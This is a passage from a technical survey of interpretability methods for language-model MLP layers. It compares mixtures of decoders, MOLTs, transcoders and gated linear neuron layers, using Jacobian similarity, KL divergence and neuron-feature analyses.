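Oldfield and colleagues also trained mixtures with the same kind of dense hidden units but experts of limited rank. Accuracy fell noticeably as they lowered the rank, which supports their case for full rank. Yet even the low-rank mixtures did far better than transcoders and skip transcoders, so much of MxD's advantage seems to come from the dense hidden units. Retraining an MxD with a single always-on expert would help test this. If the error stayed as low, the other experts would be useful for labeling the computation but not needed to reproduce it.

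### What the experts respond to

Oldfield and colleagues used 34 probing tasks to test whether individual experts correspond to known concepts. In 24 of them, a simple classifier used a single expert's score to predict a property of a whole text, such as its language, its news topic or the profession in a biography. In the other ten, it predicted facts about a person, such as their occupation, from the tokens of their surname. MxDs were competitive with transcoders overall, though slightly worse on the surname tasks. The experts they inspected included ones for punctuation, months and online games.

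These tasks test the gates. The classifier uses the score rₙ·x from before the layer discards all but the top K scores, so a good result means that rₙ is a useful direction in the input. The expert's matrix does not affect the result.

Their steering test does involve the matrices. For each of 100 experts, they added 100 times the expert's output, Wₙᵀz, to the layer's output and had the model continue the prompt "Let's talk about" ten times. Two other language models rated how much the ten texts shared a theme or style and how fluent they were. MxDs scored about as well as the baselines. Steering with a transcoder feature adds the same vector at every token, but here the added vector depends on z, so the test doesn't show what a given expert does to a given input feature.

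### One map for every input

On Llama, Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoder, which adds one always-on linear map of x, had a higher loss than the MxD despite having ten million more parameters. Skip transcoders have nonetheless become a standard tool. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with versions that lack the linear map. They want the map to absorb whatever the layer does linearly, such as rotating features that pass through it, so that the sparse features can describe what is new or nonlinear. But whatever the map absorbs no longer has its own feature or gate.

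A skip connection can also lower reconstruction error without making a model behave more like the original. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, adding a linear map from the layer's input improved the reconstruction but didn't bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. In Paulo and colleagues' transcoders, a skip connection did bring them closer.

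MxDs also learn a shared part, although their design doesn't require one. On a sample prompt, the same expert had the largest coefficient for every token. This shared expert resembles the common linear part that the earlier calculation predicts for an idealized ReLU layer, but the two aren't equivalent. The skip transcoder's map is linear in x, while the shared expert contributes a₁c₁ ⊙ (Dᵀz), which has the form of an entire MLP layer multiplied by a coefficient. When Oldfield and colleagues varied K at random between 16 and 48 during training, the dominant shared expert largely disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. Even without it, all the experts still shared D and the hidden units.

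In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained sparse mixtures to imitate the middle MLP layers of three small models. Each expert is a single neuron, so the mixtures contain no uncounted dense layer unless one is added on purpose. For Pythia-70m, a mixture with 256 active neurons, all selected by the input, left 2.97 percent of the output's variance unexplained. Making 128 of them permanently active, as a shared expert, reduced this to 2.28 percent. The second design is strictly less flexible, so Boix-Adsera thinks the gain probably comes from easier training. The benefit of a shared expert may therefore reflect how mixtures train as much as the structure of the layer they imitate.

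Boix-Adsera also compared the mixtures with small dense layers, and in some cases a mixture matched a dense layer with eight times as many active neurons. This is better evidence of sparse structure than MxD's low error, because the comparison includes every active neuron in both models. The advantage mostly vanished when random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replaced the real ones, so the sparsity depends on the inputs that text produces.

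One of Boix-Adsera's theorems helps explain why. If every input is a combination of a few vectors from a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors, a sparse mixture with one rank-1 expert for each vector in the set can closely approximate any linear function. So even a layer that applied the same linear map to every input could look like a mixture of thousands of specialized experts.

### Separate low-rank transforms or shared full-rank experts

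The two designs compare as follows for a layer whose input and output both have d entries:

| | MOLT transform | MxD expert |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on | the input x | the hidden units z |
| Maximum rank | r (32 to 512 in Claude 3.5 Haiku) | d |
| Parameters of its own | d for the gate, 2dr for the matrix | d for the gate, d for the matrix |
| Parameters shared with the others | none | the encoder and D |
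| How two of them can differ | in any way their rank allows | in the scale of each output coordinate |

Each MxD expert adds few parameters, so an MxD can have many experts, each active under a narrow condition. With the mix of ranks that Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku, the 604 million parameters of the Llama MxD would be enough for only about 1,200 MOLT transforms. A MOLT gate therefore has to cover more kinds of text on average than an MxD gate, unless the MOLT is much larger.

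The effect of an open gate is easier to work out in MOLT than in MxD, because each MOLT transform connects an input feature to an output feature with a fixed strength. In an MxD expert, the input feature first passes through thousands of nonlinear hidden units, where its effect depends on the rest of the input, so the connection has no fixed strength. Transcoders were meant to remove this difficulty. The short vector cₙ only lists how much the expert scales each output coordinate, and a single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no clear meaning.

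Lindsey and colleagues learned of MxD as they were publishing their own post. They describe one key difference in implementation, which is that MxD's transforms are full rank and share parameters. They are "not yet confident" about the advantages of either choice, but suspect that low rank encourages transforms with narrower, more interpretable roles. Oldfield and colleagues' low-rank experiment doesn't show whether they are right, because all the experts in each mixture shared one small set of output directions, whereas each MOLT transform has its own. Neither team trained a MOLT and an MxD on the same layer. A fair comparison would also have to give both the same kind of input, since MxD's dense hidden units could mask any effect of rank.

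## Do sparse replacements respond to changes as the original layer does?

A replacement layer can reproduce every output in its training data and still respond wrongly when its input changes. Olah built a toy network in which a transcoder does this. A smaller version with two inputs is easy to check by hand.

### Perfect outputs, wrong slopes

Suppose the original layer has two neurons and computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). Its inputs are points of the form (t, 0) and (0, t), with t between 0 and 1, plus the point (1, 1), which turns up often. A transcoder could simply copy the two neurons, but these three features also fit the data:

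| Feature | Output weights | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) | (1, 0) | the points (t, 0) |
| ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) | (0, 1) | the points (0, t) |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) | the point (1, 1) |

The transcoder has zero reconstruction error at every data point. It is also sparser than the original layer, because only one feature is active at (1, 1), where both original neurons are active. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favors the wrong solution.

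At (1, 1), the original layer's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both rows of the transcoder's Jacobian are (1, 1). The cosine between the two Jacobians is 0.71. If x₁ rises by 0.1, only the first output should rise, but the transcoder raises both. The transcoder also responds incorrectly to larger changes. If the input moves to (0.5, 0.5), the original layer returns (0.5, 0.5), but the transcoder returns (0, 0).

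In Olah's version, the original network computes the absolute value of each input. One repeated point, with its first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this point and reproduced its output. Its ordinary features for those three inputs rotated so that they did not activate on the point. How readily such "datapoint features" formed depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strongly training encouraged sparsity.

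Olah then added a penalty on the mismatch between the Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing it for a large layer would take an enormous amount of computation, but one can estimate it by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results. In the toy network, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly rotated. The penalty also has a loophole, because a feature with large weights and a strongly negative bias can contribute a large slope while barely active. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

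### What each measure can miss

Reconstruction error counts every error in the output vector, including errors that later layers ignore. To find out which errors matter for predictions, researchers put the replacement into the model and compare the next-token probabilities before and after, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the probability after the replacement, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the predictions are identical. But a low KL divergence on ordinary text, like a low reconstruction error, is little evidence of how the replacement responds to inputs that don't occur in such text.

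Jacobian similarity tests whether a replacement responds as the original layer does, but only for very small changes. It ignores scale, so a replacement whose slopes were all half the correct size would still score 1. If the similarity is c, even the best rescaling of the replacement's Jacobian accounts for a fraction c² of the original layer's squared response to small random changes, which is 9 percent when c is 0.3.

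Shabalin and Piotrowski report all three measures for transcoders they trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoder | Variance unexplained | KL divergence | Jacobian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 active features | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |
| Ordinary, 32 active features | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Started from neuron directions, 32 active | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Pulled toward combinations of neurons, 32 active | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

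Doubling the number of active features improves every measure. With 32 active features, however, the ranking depends on the measure. The ordinary transcoder has the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest Jacobian similarity. The last transcoder gives the worst predictions but responds slightly more like the original layer than the ordinary one. These differences are small, and the table gives no error bars.

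*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found larger gaps. It trains sparse additions to a base model's MLP layers so that they imitate those of a reasoning model. When the researchers dropped one term from the training objective, the error in the hidden states stayed low, but KL divergence rose substantially once they mixed the imitation layers with the original ones.

Many studies still judge sparse replacements by their outputs alone. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in an image generator with transcoders. The images kept their composition and style and lost mainly fine detail, from which the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". The two-input example shows why that doesn't follow. A circuit is a claim about how one part affects another, and similar images don't establish that the transcoders respond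 to changes as the original MLPs do.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the transcoders' features were close copies of single neurons in the original layer.

A gated neuron has two preferred input directions, uᵢ + gᵢ and uᵢ − gᵢ, one for each sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input weights are close to one of these directions and its output weights are close to the same neuron's output weights. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. Both thresholds are far above chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 such directions per layer in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a random vector's best match among them would have a cosine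 similarity of only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, so the distinction doesn't depend only on the exact threshold.

Neuron features are a minority of all features, but they are active much more often than the others. These are the figures for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of all features | Share of feature activations |
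|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up, on average, more than half of the active features in the second half of the model for seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest average share was 14 percent. Neuron features were usually less common in the first half.

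In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as the neuron it copies, so it responded to only some of the contexts that activated the neuron. This selectivity can make a feature easier to interpret than its neuron.

### Neuron features supply almost all of the Jacobian match

The Jacobian of any group of transcoder features is the sum of their rank-1 terms. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's. The neuron features alone reached about the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Results were similar in the late layers of Gemma 3 12B and 27B, except that the other features did better in the last few layers.

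The similarity depends on how many features are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similarity of 0.20 for a Gemma Scope transcoder with about 47 active features and 0.30 for one with about 154. Even at 0.30, the transcoder captures only about 9 percent of the layer's squared response to small random changes.

They then tried the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones on each token, as many as the transcoder had active features. Without any training, these neurons had a Jacobian similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers. If all 10,240 neurons in the layer contributed equally and in perpendicular directions, the top 47 would reach a similarity of only √(47/10,240), or about 0.07. The layer's response is therefore considerably concentrated in its most active neurons.

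### The ceiling for any map of the same rank

The comparison needs an upper limit, because no matrix of rank 47 can fully match a Jacobian of much higher rank. The singular value decomposition supplies it. If the Jacobian's singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the best possible similarity for a matrix of rank k is

√[(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)]

For example, if the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, the limit is √(9/14) = 0.80 for rank 1 and √(13/14) = 0.96 for rank 2. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed this limit for each token, with k equal to the number of active transcoder features. They report that the most active neurons get most of the way to the limit.

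The selected neurons have the same rank limit as the transcoders but do clearly better, so low rank can't explain all of the transcoders' poor performance. Part of the problem is that transcoders use the wrong rank-1 terms. Lindsey and colleagues found that MOLTs match the original Jacobian better than transcoders do, and attributed this to rank. Some of the MOLTs' advantage may instead be because the transcoders' terms are poor.

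The reported gaps imply a similarity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the selected neurons, which accounts for 9 to 25 percent of the squared response. If that is most of the way to the ceiling, then the ceiling is well below 1, and any map of such low rank must miss a good deal of the layer's response. Higher-rank transforms could capture more of it, but whether they should depends on how much of the remainder is a side effect of superposition, as Olah expects some of it to be.

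### Retraining with a different random seed

A feature that reflects real structure in the layer should reappear when one retrains the transcoder from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with 64 active features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output weights (cosines above 0.7).

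With 32,000 features, about 9,800 were shared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 were shared, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide thus little more than doubled the number of shared features, to roughly the number of signed neurons in the layer.

Some of the instability may reflect incomplete training rather than a lack of structure to find. Many of the non-neuron features hardly moved during training. Their input weights had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the median for neuron features was near zero.

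The result also depends on the type of transcoder. The transcoders above keep a fixed number of features active. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold, as in Gemma Scope. With 262,000 features, these had about 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features. Most of the shared features were therefore not copies of single neurons, and what they represent is unknown. This weakens the paper's broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer.

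### Better predictions despite worse reconstruction

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, the most active neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence only with the trained linear correction, which multiplies the neurons' combined output by a matrix. They did so despite worse reconstruction. Without the correction, in Gemma 3 4B, the squared error was larger than the variance of the output, and the predictions were poor. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in other models.

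The comparison is not quite even because they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such training for the transcoders. Briefly training the transcoders the same way would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

### Are larger transforms needed?

Each neuron in a gated layer is already a rank-1 map with an input-dependent gate. If about 50 of these maps capture much of what a low-rank description can, and a fixed linear correction is enough to give good predictions, there is less reason to learn larger transforms. A MOLT would have to outperform the layer's own neurons at the same active rank, as well as a transcoder. Nobody appears to have published the comparison with the layer's neurons.

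These rank-1 terms are not quite frozen-gate maps, because Shabalin and Piotrowski used each neuron's full gradient, which includes the change in its gate. Each term's output direction is fixed, but its input direction is a mix of uᵢ and gᵢ that varies by token. Selecting the 50 most active neurons also requires comparing all of them, which is more complex than checking one weighted sum against a threshold.

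The study also leaves the main question about larger transforms open, because it includes no MOLTs or MxDs. A description that uses fifty neurons may be accurate but not short. Where neurons switch on in groups, a few transforms would give a shorter description, but neither Jacobian similarity nor KL divergence measures description length.

Transcoders also represent some concepts that individual neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases (bigrams), such as "social security". For each bigram, they selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the bigram for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The result varied with how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was only 2.6 percent for an ordinary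 transcoder and 21.7 percent for one with a different training objective. The authors are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate units.

With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders also traced more of the model's output to identifiable features than graphs built from neurons did.

### A language model with known parts

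In ordinary language models, nobody knows what the correct features are. *Sparse Transformer* (Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina) avoids this problem by training a five-layer model on short children's stories, with MLP layers that are sparse by design. Each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output, so the output is always a sum of eight known vectors with known coefficients.

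These neurons are also much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Given a description of a neuron, another language model was 87 percent accurate at telling which texts activated it. For neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss, the accuracy was 61 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true output vector they found the most similar learned one, and averaged the cosines:

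| Method | Error (fraction of output size) | Average best cosine with the true output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The SAE found the true vectors less well than the transcoder did, even though its task looks easier, because it receives the output it has to reconstruct and the true vectors would have been a valid solution. The transcoder kept its lead when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for selecting them, so the lead didn't depend on the transcoder having exactly the same form as the layer.

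Even so, the transcoder's recovery was far from complete. It had the right width, sparsity and form, and its error was only 1 percent, but the cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Low reconstruction error did not guarantee the correct parts even under these favorable conditions. The study did not compare Jacobians, which would have shown how much the incorrect directions affect the transcoder's response.

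A second experiment complicates the case for neurons. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse ones, most of them unrelated, and each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones. If the MLP layers of large models arise from similar compression, their neurons are not the most meaningful parts. A replacement built from those neurons could match the dense layer's Jacobian very well and still fail to show the simpler computation that the layer approximates.

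### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

The transcoders discussed so far each imitate a single layer. Olah points out that this limits how far their mechanism can depart from the original's, because each transcoder has to produce the correct intermediate result. Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used for circuit tracing, relax this constraint by letting a feature write to later layers too.

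*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy network with two MLP layers. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was active on any of them. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly.

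Blocking the second layer from reading the two XOR results stops the original network from computing the answer, but the transcoder's circuit doesn't show this dependence. Using a separate transcoder for each layer preserved the two steps, because the second transcoder had to work from the second layer's actual input.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's output weights concatenated across all layers. At an activation of 1, a feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4.

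Real models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas single-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble the original neurons least. Both findings are indirect, and a real model might sometimes use a shallow lookup table, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be accurate.

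### Large interventions

Jacobians describe small changes, but interpretability researchers often switch a feature off completely or add a large vector to a layer. The two kinds of response are connected. For a change δ, the change in the layer's output is the average Jacobian along the path from x to x + δ, multiplied by δ:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + sδ) δ ds

A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 at x = 0, so extrapolating from that point gives no change in output when x is raised to 3. The output actually rises by 2, because the slope is 1 over the last two-thirds of the path, which makes the average slope 2/3. To predict the effect of a large intervention correctly, a replacement needs the right average slope along the whole path, but published Jacobian similarities measure agreement only at the starting point. Much of the path may lie far from any activation that ordinary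 text produces.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses this idea to trace what happens when researchers inject a strong concept vector into a model. It adds up the effects over a series of increasing strengths instead of relying on a single derivative. For weak interventions, a single derivative can be a useful guide. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), gradients predicted the effects of small changes to SAE features better than a simple classifier's coefficients did. Those gradients came from the original model, however, so the result doesn't show that a replacement would have the right gradients.

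Testing groups of features separately can also miss interactions between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the addition features cut accuracy to 30.6 percent. Of these features, 63 closely match neurons and 24 don't. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed only the 63, accuracy was 75.2 percent. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and they consider those features artifacts of training. But the 24 seem to matter once the other 63 are gone, since removing both groups lowered accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone.

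The most direct check is to intervene in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an example in which researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to explain why a model gave the capital of Texas as its answer. When they replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". The test was partly independent of the transcoder because the original model produced the answer, although the features came from the transcoder. It confirms that the feature has the predicted effect, but not that every step in the explanation is correct.

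Researchers can also train replacements on interventions. *STR* (2026) replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder and trains it together with a steering vector. The training rewards the desired behavior on some prompts while the vector is active, and on others it keeps the predictions close to those of the original model without steering. This is meant to reduce the side effects of steering, but it doesn't make the replacement more faithful, because the original layer might well have produced those side effects too. To make it more faithful, researchers would have to train it to match the original layer's response to the same disturbance. They could easily collect this data, since they can run an MLP layer on any vector.

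## Networks trained with gated linear neurons from the start

A replacement layer can misrepresent the layer it replaces. This problem doesn't arise if a model's own MLP layers are gated linear maps, because the gated linear description is then exact, but a language model built this way might predict text less well. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trained such models and found that they did well, at least at small scale.

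### A large pool of neurons with no activation function

Schug's layer, sgatlin (for "sparsely gated linear neurons"), computes

S(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) vᵢ(uᵢ·x)

The sum includes only the few neurons that a gating network selects for the token. Neuron i applies its input weights uᵢ to the token's vector x and multiplies the result by its output weights vᵢ, with no activation function in between. It therefore contributes the rank-1 matrix vᵢuᵢᵀ, scaled by the gate aᵢ(x).

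The gating network compresses x to 128 numbers and gives each neuron a score, a weighted sum of those numbers. The highest-scoring neurons become active, and their scores serve as the gates. Schug avoids computing every score separately by arranging the neurons in a grid and adding a row score and a column score to get each neuron's score. Suppose the row scores are 5, 2 and 1 and the column scores are 4, 3 and 0. These six scores determine the scores of all nine neurons, and the top two neurons, with scores of 9 and 8, are both in the first row.

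Each layer has 16 grids with eight active neurons each, so the linear map for a token has rank at most 128. In the largest models, which have 4 billion parameters, Schug's settings give 160,000 neurons per layer, and fewer than 0.1 percent of them are active for any given token.

### Perplexity at equal compute

Schug compared sgatlin with an ordinary GELU layer, a SwiGLU layer and two mixture-of-experts layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate networks, called experts, and runs only a few on each token. One mixture had 16 large experts and ran two per token. The other, PEER, has single-neuron experts like sgatlin's, but with an activation function.

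Schug trained all the models on SlimPajama, a text dataset of 627 billion tokens, using several model sizes at each of four compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The mixtures of experts did better than the dense layers. Schug reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across the budgets, but describes it a little more cautiously in the main text as "competitive". The comparisons appear as graphs, and the paper gives exact perplexities only for variants of sgatlin. Schug chose the learning rate and similar settings on a SwiGLU model, so they shouldn't have favored sgatlin.

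These budgets are very small by current standards, and models given equal compute can differ greatly in size. At the width of the 4-billion-parameter model, an sgatlin layer has about 46 times as many parameters as a SwiGLU layer but uses an eighth as many multiplications per token. Its lead over dense layers could therefore come from its size and sparsity rather than from its linear neurons. As Schug acknowledges, fewer multiplications may not make training faster, because current chips are designed for dense computation.

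### Why removing the activation function helped

A separate experiment held the size fixed. Schug took a 1.2-billion-parameter sgatlin model, put an activation function back on each neuron, and trained it with the largest budget. The middle column below gives each function's gate at a pre-activation of −1:

| Activation function | Gate at −1 | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 21.09 |
| GELU | 0.16 | 20.84 |
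| Swish | 0.27 | 20.64 |
| None | 1 | 18.19 |

Replacing the gating network with PEER's changed much less, giving a perplexity of 18.30.

Schug concludes that selecting the top neurons already provides enough nonlinearity. The order of the four results suggests a further reason. Only 128 neurons are selected, and a ReLU would zero any with a negative pre-activation, leaving even fewer to contribute to the output. Swish passes more of a moderately negative value than GELU does, and it did slightly better. The results fit this explanation, but four are too few to establish it.

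The layer has a second source of nonlinearity because each active neuron multiplies two linear functions of x, one of which is its gate aᵢ(x). A strongly active SwiGLU neuron does much the same. As with SwiGLU, a map that holds the gates fixed therefore gives only half the change in output that a small rescaling of x produces.

Schug's description of the layer as linear "given the gating weights" is still correct, but each linear map holds for only one input. The output can also jump, because a neuron that overtakes another in the ranking may enter with a gate well above zero.

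### Swapping the gates between two prompts

A token's gates determine its linear map, so one can compare maps by comparing gates, without training a replacement model. Schug did this in a four-layer sgatlin model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a sentence about a dog named Max, the gates at "dog" resembled those at words for other animals, and the gates at "Max" resembled those at other names. For "wore", even the nearest matches had dissimilar gates and no obvious connection to the word.

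Some of this grouping may come from the design of the gating network. Neurons in the same row or column of a grid share part of their score, and Schug found that they tended to be active together. So neurons that switch on together don't necessarily correspond to anything in the language.

Schug then tested whether the gates affect factual recall. The test used noun-adjective pairs common in the stories, as in "The turtle was slow", with a different adjective for each noun. Schug gave the model "The turtle was" but, at a chosen layer and token, replaced its gates with those from a prompt with another noun. The vector entering that layer was unchanged, so the swap changed only the linear map the layer applied to it.

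Let m be the model's score for "slow" minus its score for the other noun's adjective. Schug measures the effect of a swap as

E = (m_swapped − m_original) / (m_other − m_original)

where m_other is the value on the other noun's prompt. E is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the preference shifts all the way to its value on that prompt.

The effects were moderate. Swapping gates at the noun had more effect than swapping them at the last token, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun. Swapping gates in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but swapping them in all layers had a much larger effect. Schug suggests that other parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, also store some of these facts.

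However, a moderate value of E is hard to interpret. Suppose m is 4 on the turtle prompt and −4 on the other. If the swap only erased the model's preference, m would be 0 and E would be 0.5, even though the new gates had not supplied the other noun's fact. Gates from a third noun would be a helpful control, because they might erase "slow" but shouldn't favor the second noun's adjective.

### Bilinear layers: products without a switch

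Without the selection step, sgatlin would be a bilinear layer, with every neuron always active. Pearce and colleagues trained transformers with bilinear layers and compared them with transformers that used the usual activation function. The loss was the same for equal training time and slightly higher with bilinear layers for equal amounts of data. Switching neurons on and off is therefore not essential in language modeling, at least at the scale they tested.

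In a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses sentiment after a negation such as "not". They took an SAE feature in one layer's output and used that layer's weights to compute the eigenvectors that determine it. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stood out. A product of two quantities can be written as a difference of two squares, so it gives a pair of opposite eigenvalues like these. Here the two quantities are roughly the amounts of negation and of negative sentiment in the input, so the feature responds strongly only when both are present.

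The two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.76 with the real feature's activation on tokens where it was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. But in the three language models they tested, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation, again on tokens where the feature was active. The method still depends partly on data, because the output features come from SAEs. Pearce and colleagues also caution that an eigenvector need not have a single meaning.

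### How much of the work the gates do

Earlier researchers separated the gates from the linear weights and studied which of them need training. In *Gated Linear Networks*, Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019) set the gates with random hyperplanes that divide the input space and stay fixed during training. Each neuron stores one weight vector for each combination of sides of its hyperplanes and uses the one for the sides the input falls on. A neuron with four hyperplanes therefore has 16 weight vectors.

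Every neuron outputs a probability p, and the next layer converts it back to log(p/(1 − p)) before applying its own weights. This conversion cancels the sigmoid function that produced the probability, so the whole network computes

p(x) = σ(W_L(x) … W₂(x)W₁(x) h(x))

where h(x) contains the converted input values. Without gates, the product of matrices would collapse into a single linear map. With random gates, Veness and colleagues matched the performance of conventionally trained MLPs on standard tasks after one pass through the data. The first paper on these networks, *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017), proves that a large enough one can learn any continuous density function, given suitable gates. Gates can thus be useful without being learned, if there are enough of them.

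Learned gates are much better than random ones on harder images. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, used two copies of a ReLU network, one to compute the gates and the other to apply its own weights with those gates. On CIFAR-10, fixed random gates reached 67.1 percent accuracy. Gates taken from a trained network, with only the weights retrained from scratch, reached 79.7 percent, close to the ordinary network's 80.3. They conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. Learned gates could add much less on handwritten digits, where random gates already reached 96 percent and the ordinary network reached 98.

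*Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) goes further by giving the weight network a vector of ones instead of the image, while the gating network still receives the image. On CIFAR-10, a version of VGG-16, a standard image network, scored 93.4 percent with this design, compared with 93.6 percent for the ordinary network. With the gates frozen, the output doesn't depend on the image, so in the equation f(x) = A(x)x + b(x), A(x) is zero and b(x) is the entire output. The weight network is simple only because a complete ReLU network computes the gates.

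The deep linearly gated network removes that ReLU network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, proposed it as a way to keep both parts understandable. A purely linear network computes each gate's pre-activation, so every gate just compares a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold. These are the accuracies that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report for VGG-16, where every gated version receives the image only through its gates:

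| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 93.6% | 73.4% |
| Gates from a linear network with max-pooling | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| Gates from a purely linear network | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Linear network without gates | 37.8% | 15.4% |

Linear gates recover most of the accuracy but fall short by 6.6 percentage points with ten classes and 11.9 with a hundred. Max-pooling makes the gating network nonlinear again and recovers much of the loss. Some of the difficulty of recognizing images must therefore lie in computing the gates.

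### Where the difficulty goes in a language model

sgatlin's gates look simple by comparison. Each score is one weighted sum of x, and the gating network holds only about 0.2 percent of the layer's parameters in the 4-billion-parameter model. But it performs about 70 percent of the layer's multiplications, so most of the arithmetic goes into choosing neurons rather than applying them. A neuron's own score also doesn't determine whether it is active, because it has to rank among the top eight of the 10,000 neurons in its grid.

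The gates are simple functions of x, but attention and earlier layers have already processed the text to produce x, so x is not itself a simple function of the text. A deep linearly gated network meets a much stricter requirement, that the gates depend linearly on the original image, and meeting it lowered accuracy. sgatlin's gates are simple within each layer, but simple gates may be sufficient only because of the processing in earlier layers. Explaining why "turtle" selects a particular set of neurons would require explaining the vector that those layers produced.

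The results show that gated linear neurons can be enough for language modeling at the scales tested, but sgatlin's perplexity is not evidence of how an ordinary MLP layer works. ReLU, bilinear and sgatlin layers can all support a working language model, and training fits the weights to whichever form the designer chose. Whether a SwiGLU layer in an existing model computes like a layer of gated linear neurons depends on its own weights and on how its output responds when its input changes.
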